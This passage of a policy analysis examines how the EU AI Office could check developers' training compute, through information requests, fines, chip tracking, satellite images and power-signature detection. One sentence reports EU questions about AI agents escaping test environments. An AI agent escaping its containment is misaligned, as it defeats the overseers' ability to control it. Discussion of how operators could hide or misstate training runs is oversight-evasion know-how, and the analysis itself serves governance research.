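If that description is right, a data centre in Spain or Ireland that wants new Nvidia chips would have to establish whether its large customers are Chinese. Its operator would be identifying customers in the Union because of American law, and the information would go to Washington. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would need over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule's threshold is low enough to cover the Chinese customers that matter for the AI Act. The rule would not help identify the Californian company or a European one.

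The rule weakens the argument that customer identification is impractical. If operators in the Union have to ask these questions anyway, an EU duty would extend them to customers of other nationalities and require operators to send the answers to a second recipient. The rule also shows that governments may want the information for different reasons. ChinaTalk complains in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that, without such a scheme, Washington cannot tell how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The AI Office, by contrast, would want to know about a large training run even if the customer were in Paris.

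### Confidentiality, cost and customers who leave

Developers treat the size of their training runs as a business secret, and a rival could learn a good deal from the number of chips and the dates of a rental. Egan and Heim argue that the provider already knows how much computing power each customer uses, so keeping a record would not intrude on anyone's privacy. That is a good answer for records that stay with the provider, but if the provider has to pass them to an authority, the authority could leak them too. Limiting the report to the customer's name, chip type, chip-hours and dates would reduce the damage from a leak, and the AI Office already handles more sensitive documents from developers. Access to code or training data would raise much more serious concerns, but checking the amount of computation does not require it.

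The cost should be moderate for the same reason. Very few companies rent enough chips for a large training run, whereas banks spend heavily on customer identification because they have millions of customers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A provider usually knows who is spending that much. Classifying workloads would cost more, since providers would have to develop the methods and deal with false alarms, but a duty to keep records could begin without it.

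The objection that developers would move their computing abroad is more serious for the Union than for the United States. Egan and Heim think the United States could achieve a lot on its own because American companies own so much of the world's computing power, although they also want other countries to join. A duty limited to data centres in the Union would cover around 5 per cent of world capacity, and a developer that wanted to avoid being reported could rent computing power in Texas. The Data Act also makes leaving easier, because from January 2027 it bans fees for switching providers.

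Companies that build data centres are less likely to leave than those that rent them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the returns on data centres and finds that the time needed to connect a site to power matters more than energy costs or taxes. If that is right, a short report about a few large customers would hardly influence where a company builds. It could still influence where those customers train, in which case the Union would have the data centres but fewer of the training runs it wanted to know about.

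The Union could instead apply the duty to any compute provider that sells cloud services in Europe, covering the provider's machines worldwide. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell such services in the Union, so this would bring in much of the relevant capacity. An American company would then have to report to Brussels on an American customer's use of machines in Texas. Heim and colleagues warn that this kind of oversight can make foreign customers distrust a provider, and the American government would probably object too.

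A duty on the developer would cause less conflict. The Union could require any company that notifies a model with systemic risk to name its compute provider and authorise that provider to confirm the chip-hours to the AI Office. The Californian company would accept this as a condition of selling in Paris, and the cloud firm in Texas would be acting with its customer's permission. A developer that sells nothing in the Union would not have given this permission, so the Commission would have to get the information from the cloud firm or another government.

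## What can the Commission do to a company outside the Union?

If a developer outside the Union has a general-purpose model on the Union market, the Commission can demand documents from it, test the model, require its withdrawal and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the Commission cannot search a building in San Francisco or take money from an American bank account. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the outcome depends mostly on how much it owns or sells in the Union.

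### Where the Union's authority ends

International law distinguishes between making a rule and enforcing it. A government may make rules for conduct abroad that has a sufficient connection with its territory, and selling to its residents is a widely accepted connection. In the Wood Pulp case of 1988, the Court of Justice held that European competition law applied to foreign producers who had agreed abroad to fix prices, because they carried out the agreement by selling in the Community. The AI Act applies to a Californian developer with customers in Paris on much the same basis.

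The Commission's powers of physical enforcement end at the Union's border. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international custom or a treaty permits it. Commission officials would therefore need consent from the United States to inspect a data centre in Texas, even if the developer that trained a model there was breaking EU law.

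Documents are a less clear case, because a company's own staff can collect them and no foreign official has to enter the country. In 2024 the Commission searched the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. The President of the Union's General Court refused to suspend the demand. The ruling was only interim, but it suggests that a company with offices in the Union cannot refuse to hand over files just because they are stored outside it.

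Article 54 creates a point of contact for companies without such offices. A developer established outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. The Commission can write to the representative instead of the developer, or to both. Open-source developers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk.

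The representative is often a specialist firm with no stake in the developer, and Article 101 allows fines only on the developer. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is breaching the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. The Office then has a warning but loses its contact in the Union when it needs one.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the provider of any general-purpose model for its technical documentation and any other information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect an infringement. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider must supply, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer.

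The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes formal powers as the next step when technical dialogue with a developer is not enough. Dialogue had produced mixed results before those powers applied. In March 2026, an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the training data summary the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

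Outsiders can also prompt a request. A business that builds its product on someone else's model can use a form on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain about the model's developer. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler.

Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for model developers, 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whether they breach a duty, ignore a request, deny access or disregard a corrective measure. Mondaq gives these figures correctly, but *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request. Those lower figures come from Article 99, where they apply to false information given to national authorities and certification bodies.

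If the Californian company has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, it risks a fine of up to €60 million for not answering. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because the higher of the two amounts applies. That is roughly what the computing for a run just above 10^25 FLOP costs at current rental prices, so the maximum fine would be a significant expense even for a start-up with no sales.

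Article 91 covers only providers, so a developer that has not released its model can contest the request by arguing that it is not a provider until it places something on the market. It is uncertain whether the Commission may use a formal request to find out whether the Act applies. Refusing is riskier if the company also sells an older model in the Union, because the Commission can argue that the two models come from the same pre-training run and that it needs the training records to check.

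### Evaluations with access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself if the developer's answers are not enough to assess compliance. If the model has systemic risk, the Office can also test it to investigate a risk at Union level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, the Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of national representatives.

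*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the Commission's procedural rules, allows it to ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (parameters), and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and it can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not spoil the tests. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, so that the developer does not learn which weaknesses the Office is looking for.

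Before August 2026, developers decided whether to give the Commission access to their models. Earlier that year, OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now adopt a decision that sets a deadline for access, and a developer that misses it risks a fine. But the Commission still cannot connect itself to a server in Texas, so it needs someone at the company to create an account.

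An evaluation would help the Office test a model more than it would help measure a training run. The hosting infrastructure runs the finished model and may be far from the cluster that trained it. The weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, and estimating compute requires both. The source code might include the training software, but the chip-hours are in billing records and logs. The Office would therefore still have to request those records and logs under Article 91.

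The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous twelve months. This requirement is sensible, but much of the expertise is in firms that the developers hire. Christoph thinks the pool of qualified evaluators is already very small.

### Corrective measures and withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. It can take each of these measures only where "necessary and appropriate", so a late notification alone would hardly justify a withdrawal.

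The AI Office may discuss the matter with the developer first. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often avoid a formal finding of infringement by promising to change their behaviour. The Californian company could offer to let its cloud firm confirm its chip-hours. It is doubtful that this would count as reducing a systemic risk, but it could be part of a broader package.

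The procedural rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It can keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent infringement, which could matter a great deal to a developer in the weeks before a release.

The legal basis for interim measures against a model looks open to challenge. The Act does not expressly allow the Commission to order them, and the Commission adopted the rules under provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the rules only let it act sooner.

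The Commission depends on the developer to carry out its measures. Withdrawing a model that runs on servers in Texas means the company closes its European customers' accounts. If the company does not, the Commission can fine it, but nothing in Articles 88 to 94 lets the Commission block the service.

### Fines and the developer's rights

The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer has made, including under a code of practice.

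Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the Union's product-safety rules. The Commission must give reasons for its decisions, explain how to challenge them, and normally allow at least ten working days for comments before it takes a measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then see the documents the findings rely on, but generally only its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes that the Commission has five years to impose a fine. The developer can challenge the fine before the Union's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

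Under these minimum periods, the Commission could fine a company within a few months, but its record under the Digital Services Act suggests it would take much longer. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

A Commission fine is directly enforceable in every member state. If the developer does not pay, the Commission can use national procedures to seize its bank accounts, equipment or claims against customers in the Union. It has no such means in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce fines imposed by foreign governments.

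### No inspections for models

The Act gives the Commission no power to enter a model developer's premises, even in the Union. This is unusual for a law that the Commission enforces itself. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, the Commission can inspect the premises of a very large online platform and of other companies that may have relevant information.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office inspection powers, but only over AI systems, the finished products built on models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) did not change Articles 51 to 55 and 88 to 94, the main provisions on models with systemic risk and their enforcement. The table shows how much weaker the Commission's powers over models now are than the other powers listed.

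| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems that the Office supervises | Very large online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The developer must answer | Voluntary, or compulsory if made by decision | Voluntary, or compulsory if made by decision |
| Inspection of premises | No | Yes, in the Union | Yes |
| Order to preserve documents | No express power | Yes | Yes |
| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover | Up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover |
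| Highest fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | The same for most infringements, 7 per cent or €35 million for prohibited practices | 6 per cent of turnover |

Daily penalties put pressure on a company that delays. At the maximum rate, they would equal a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover after 219 days and would then keep growing. A model developer, by contrast, knows the maximum fine for a single refusal. The Commission could send a new request and fine a second refusal, but it would have to repeat the procedure.

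The AI Office's lack of power to order a model's developer to preserve documents may matter more for training runs. The developer's logs could show how many chips it used and for how long, but it may want to delete them after training to free up storage. The AI Office can order the provider of an AI system to keep such records, but for a model it has to rely on the technical documentation and on the developer's interest in being able to prove its figures.

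In some cases the Office might be able to use its powers over AI systems to learn about a model. If the Californian company offers a chatbot built on its own model and has an office in Dublin, officials investigating the chatbot could enter that office, copy data on any medium and question staff. They may use what they find only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act includes the rules on models.

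The company would object if the officials' real purpose was to get the training logs. An inspection has to serve the Office's supervision of the system, and under the amendments' recitals the Office may not circumvent the limits on its powers. It could probably use a training log that it came across, but not go to Dublin to look for one. The Office also has little to inspect for yet. Until the rules for high-risk systems apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, it can mainly investigate prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

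An inspection in the Union does not guarantee cooperation either. In December 2025 the Commission inspected the Chinese-founded shopping platform Temu in Ireland without notice, under a law on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests about its organisation, IT systems and business records, and may have obstructed the investigation.

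### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from an announcement. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, on the weekend of Saturday 29 August.

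The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, and the news site Arab48 reports that some were Chinese. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published a summary of their data nor joined informal dialogues. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 to this second set alone, while Borak and Boursorama apply it to all the requests, so the exact total is unclear.

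None of these accounts mentions training compute. The questions about training concerned the content of the data, which is not a reliable guide to the number of operations. The additional questions to developers of models with systemic risk concerned Article 55, which covers evaluations, risks, incidents and security. The Commission does not appear to have published the letters, so they may have included a question about compute. Mätzler says the Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. That check requires them to calculate their training compute.

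There was also some confusion about whether companies had to reply. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under other EU laws, a company can ignore a simple request but can be fined for giving a false answer. The 2026 amendments introduced the same distinction for AI systems, but Article 91 has no voluntary version for models. It obliges the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 makes failure to do so punishable. If the Commission relied on Article 91, the only provision that lets it send such requests to model developers, replies were compulsory despite the title. A company that stayed silent could still argue that the wording had misled it, so the Commission would be wise to ask again before imposing a fine.

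Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by 9 November the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers. She also said that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Office asked how many times their agents had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that these did not give the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press.

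She mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have opened one against a model developer, ordered an evaluation under Article 92 or imposed a fine under Article 101. This is unsurprising after four months, but it means no large developer has yet tested the Commission's powers by refusing to comply.

### Who would do the work

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave Parliament these figures in a reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, adding that most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

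Forty people can read the replies of 30 companies, and one engineer with the right documents needs a few days at most to check whether a declared compute figure is plausible. Testing a leading model takes much more work. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for this, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If several developers release new models in the same month, the Office will still have to choose which to examine.

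The 2026 amendments require the Union to give the Office adequate resources but leave the amount to the annual budget. They also add to its work. When a national authority reports a suspected infringement by an AI system under the Office's supervision, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. It can recover its costs from companies whose systems break the rules, but no provision lets it do the same for models. Supervision of training runs therefore competes for staff with tasks that have deadlines and, in some cases, their own funding.

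### A developer with large European revenue

The Commission has the most leverage over companies such as Google and Microsoft, which earn a lot of money in the Union and own offices and data centres there. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at more than €9 billion. The Commission could collect it in Europe, so Alphabet would gain little by ignoring the fine.

These companies sometimes change their products under pressure. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the Union's competition law for large online platforms. In September Google changed its search results so that its own services no longer appeared first, etailment reports. But Google had resisted for years, and changing a search page is easier than changing how a model is trained.

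Leaving the Union market can become attractive to a company with less business there. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and makes a profit of 25 per cent on its sales. If 20 per cent of its sales are in the Union, it earns €500 million a year there, and the maximum fine is €300 million. It would rather pay the fine than leave, but would prefer to answer the Commission's request and avoid both. If only 4 per cent of its sales are in the Union, it earns €100 million a year there, and the same fine would equal three years of that profit. Leaving would avoid future fines, but it would not cancel a fine for a past infringement.

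Withdrawal is a stronger threat than a fine, but it would also hurt European customers. Thousands of businesses may have built their products on the model, and they would have to replace it quickly. The Commission would also have to expect Washington to react. It therefore seems very unlikely to withdraw a popular model over an incorrect compute figure. Delaying a new model is more plausible, because nobody depends on it yet.

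This leverage is probably enough to obtain ordinary information about a training run. Stating the number of chips and the dates takes the developer almost no effort, while refusing puts its European sales at risk. A developer that replies on time with a false figure is harder to deal with, because the Commission would have to discover that the figure was false before it could impose a fine.

### A developer that releases its weights

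If a developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The Commission can still require the developer to withdraw the model, and the developer can remove the weights from its website. But the developer cannot delete copies that others have made, so a recall would depend mostly on users agreeing to delete theirs.

Interim measures would only help before publication, and the AI Office would need to know about the release in advance. This is why Recital 112 stresses early notice for open-source models.

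An open-weight model is easier to test than a closed one. The Office can download the weights and start immediately, without asking for access or revealing what it is looking for. It would still need the developer's help to establish the training compute, unless the developer has published the number of training tokens.

The effect of a fine depends on the company's other business in the Union. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models but earns billions from advertising in the Union, so the Commission could collect a fine from it. A Chinese laboratory that publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe may have no assets there. It still has to appoint a representative if its model has systemic risk, but it may ignore that duty if it ignores the rest of the Act.

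The Commission would then have to turn to the model's users. A European company that builds a high-risk product on the model needs information about it to meet its own duties. National authorities can act against the product, and a cautious business may choose a different model. This would reduce the model's commercial use in the Union, but would not affect private users or how the laboratory trains its next model.

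### A developer with no European business

A developer with no customers, offices or partners in the Union is probably outside the Act. If the Commission disagreed, perhaps because somebody had brought the model into the Union, it could send the developer a request and eventually fine it, but the developer might not pay.

This has already happened under the Union's data-protection law. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition service for police forces from billions of photographs it collected from the internet, including pictures of Europeans. Between 2022 and 2024, the authorities of four member states imposed the following penalties on it.

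| Country | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying with the earlier order | 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the €95.7 million. It argues that it has no place of business or customers in the Union and that European data-protection law does not apply to it. The Italian authority also ordered it, without success, to appoint a representative in the Union. The AI Act's rules on models do not provide for daily penalties. France's additional €5.2 million came from such a penalty, so they would not have made much difference against a company like Clearview.

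In one respect, the Commission would be in a weaker position than the authorities that fined Clearview. Data-protection law can apply to a company that monitors the behaviour of people in the Union, even if it sells nothing there. The AI Act's rules on models have no express equivalent. A developer that trains a model in Texas on rented chips and sells it only to Americans therefore has a better argument than Clearview had that the law does not apply to it.

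Clearview could do without Europe because it sells mainly to American police forces, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on training usually wants customers everywhere, and its investors will expect it to enter the European market at some point. An unpaid fine would then become an obstacle, because authorities could seize any money the company earned in the Union. This gives companies that plan to expand into Europe a reason to cooperate, but it has little effect on a military contractor or a laboratory supported by a foreign government.

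The Dutch authority also tried to put pressure on Clearview by warning Dutch organisations that they could be fined for using the service, and by looking into holding the company's directors personally responsible. The Commission could not fine the directors of a model developer, because Article 101 allows it to fine only the developer. Warning users would put pressure on the developer only if it had users in the Union.

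## Could an undeclared training run be found?

The AI Office has little chance of finding an undeclared training run, at least before the resulting model goes on sale, though it has a reasonable chance of noticing a badly understated compute figure. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues treat the two problems separately. An official checking a declared figure starts with a known model and its documentation. To establish that no run went undeclared, the Office would have to find out who has enough chips for a large run and what those chips were used for.

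### Checking a declared figure

The Office can estimate a run's training compute from the developer's hardware records, from the size of the model and its training data, and from energy use, then compare the results. The Californian company's 43 gigawatt-hours, for example, correspond to about 6.2 × 10^25 operations if the chips reach 40 per cent of their rated speed. Erben and colleagues caution that the energy data must be detailed enough for this purpose. A yearly total for the whole company would be too coarse.

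Cost is a rougher guide. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, half the cost at a rental price of $2 per H100-hour. An invoice could still reveal a large understatement of compute. At $2 an hour, the Californian company would pay about $86 million for its 43.2 million chip-hours, whereas a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP should cost about $13 million.

Even honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two between the hardware method and the method based on model size, according to Erben and colleagues. They consider a gap of more than a factor of ten implausible and would treat it as evidence of non-compliance, but gaps between those two limits are ambiguous. If the Californian company declared 9 × 10^24 while its hardware records showed 6.2 × 10^25, the sevenfold gap would be hard to explain innocently, but the Office would still have to ask for the inputs behind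 each estimate. The comparison is of little use close to the Act's threshold, because figures on either side of it, such as 9 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25, are within the normal range of disagreement.

A more basic weakness is that the developer supplies nearly all the figures. If it falsified them consistently, the estimates would still agree with one another. Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot detect this kind of fraud. The authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to check the figures directly.

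The cloud firm's billing records would provide an outside check. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily request these records themselves and submit them as proof of compliance. That would avoid a legal dispute over data held in Texas.

Once a model is on sale, the Office can also estimate its training compute from its test scores, as Epoch AI does. This method requires no confidential documents, so it would suit spot checks of models that their developers place well below the threshold. A surprisingly good score could also come from better algorithms or from distillation, so it would justify questioning the developer but would not prove that a declaration was false.

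The most thorough check is to repeat part of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a data centre that both sides trust, where a verifier reruns part of the declared work to confirm that it took place. In the related "proof-of-training" protocols, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals, and the verifier replays selected stretches of training between those copies. Ansari says these protocols still need research. They would also require the developer to hand over code and data that the Office does not need for a simple compute estimate.

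### Ruling out undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues define the Office's task as identifying who has access to large clusters and making sure that none of them has put a model on the Union market without notifying the Commission. This is narrower than accounting for every large run in the world. Released models are much easier to deal with than unreleased ones. If an unexpectedly capable model goes on sale in Paris, the Office can test it and send its developer a request for information, but it has nothing to test if the developer uses the model only internally.

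To find a run before the model is released, the Office would need evidence about the machines. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to show that a group of chips is not carrying out a large run. One is to show that the chips are incapable of it. The other is for the operator to keep a register of workloads showing that a large enough share of the chips' working hours went to something else.

A site with 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million of them at 40 per cent utilisation. The operator would have to account for about 97 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out an undeclared run of that size. At Colossus 2, the largest known site, the figure is 99.8 per cent.

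### Whistleblowers

An engineer who worked on an undeclared run knows its purpose and real size, and can say which documents would prove them. The AI Office has had a reporting tool for such people since 24 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of model developers can all use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

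Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can also answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Those questions could matter a lot for training runs, since a first message may mention a secret model but not the number of chips. Pingen reports that the Office should respond within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A tip about a run in progress may therefore need a faster response than the rules guarantee.

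The Office's two other reporting channels are less suitable. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that the general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, and that businesses using the channel for downstream providers must sign their complaints. Those businesses also rarely know how a model was trained.

Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation by their employers. This protection would do little for an engineer in Texas with an American employer and contract. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* draws a parallel with US regulators, which accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them. The Office needs nobody's consent to receive a tip, but it cannot count on getting one, and a lack of tips does not show that no undeclared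 run took place.

### Chip sales

Sales records show who could carry out a large run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

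The limit is far too high for the AI Act's purposes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can pass 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and a million chips of that speed would make a hundred such clusters. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is or who rents it.

Sellers have better records. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales, but add that only a minority are in the Union. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that data centres need many other specialised components, whose suppliers also have useful documents. Some of those suppliers are European, such as Schneider Electric, a French company that makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. The Union could in principle, without US help, require it to report large orders. These would show a building's owner and approximate size, but not its tenants.

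### Satellite images and power supply

Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It uses the number and diameter of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and therefore how much power the computers use. It then estimates the number of chips from the types the owner is known to have bought.

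The results are quite accurate for such indirect evidence. Epoch AI calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious cooling fans outside.

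Small sites are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. Their figure comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer, whose software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. The cooling equipment at a site with only 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster that small would need almost ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the method covers most sites where a developer would want to train a model above the Act's threshold. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that someone determined to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

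A site's power supply can provide further evidence. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour. It detected rising emissions from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2, far above the levels expected from the plant's permit. This method only works for sites that burn their own fuel on a large scale. For others, an investigator would need electricity records from the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 137 American cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady amounts of power, so even those records can mislead.

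None of this shows what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for computing. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative". At 40 per cent utilisation, the site could pass 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half, but it would look the same from above if its chips were used only to answer customers' questions.

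### Telling training from other work

Electricity use may reveal more if somebody measures it continuously at the site. During training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, so the whole cluster's consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering customers' questions does not produce this rhythm, because the questions arrive irregularly.

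*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs in simulated five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The result assumes that the operator does not try to hide its training and that the meter takes at least two readings per second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that did no training would still set off about three false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre.

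Measurements on individual chips have given similar results. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a current probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98.2 per cent using the chip's built-in monitoring data.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours. His software learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything different. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for 20,000 chips, each with its own sensor, inspectors would get more than 50,000 false alarms a day, so they would probably have to monitor a sample of the chips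 instead. The experiment used a very small model, and the method requires a sensor on the operator's own hardware and reference recordings from it.

In April 2026 Ansari could not find a published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's two papers now give some rates, but only from simulations and a single chip. Ansari considers methods that combine power with other cluster data ready for use when operators cooperate, and one classifier identified training with 95 per cent accuracy in that setting. These methods are therefore more useful for confirming an honest operator's reports than for catching an operator who hides a training run.

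A meter can show that training is taking place, but not whether it is one large run or several small ones, or whose model is being trained. The Office would need the operator's records of customers and chip-hours to determine that. All of these methods are less effective when a run is spread over several sites.

### Mechanisms built into chips

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total could, in theory, solve much of the problem. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Ansari considers its counters weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because they are meant for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them. Nobody has built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter for this purpose. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for such chips to become widespread. Even if manufacturers started now, regulators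 could not rely on these chips before about 2032.

Location checks are closer to practical use. A chip exchanges signals with servers at known locations, and the travel time shows its maximum distance from each server. According to research that Ansari cites, a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The AI Office could then learn whether a cluster is in Texas or Spain, but not what it is computing. Chip makers would have to support the checks and owners would have to leave them switched on, so the Union would need their agreement or that of the governments with authority over them.

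### What the Office could do from Brussels

The table sorts the evidence by whose cooperation the AI Office would need.

| Evidence | Readiness | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the developer's own figures | Usable now | The developer, which must answer if its model is on the Union market |
| Test scores of a released model | Usable now, with errors of about a factor of two | None |
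| Tips from whistleblowers | Usable now | None from the company or the host state |
| Satellite images and public documents | Usable now, mainly above 10 megawatts | None |
| Sellers' records of chip sales | Usable now | The seller, or a government that can compel it |
| Cloud firms' billing records | Usable now | The cloud firm, or a government that can compel it |
| Power meters at a site | Tested in simulations and on single chips | The operator, and the host state for an official inspection |
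| Physical inspections of data centres | Usable now | The host state, and normally the operator |
| Tamper-resistant meters in chips | Years away | Chip makers, owners and several governments |

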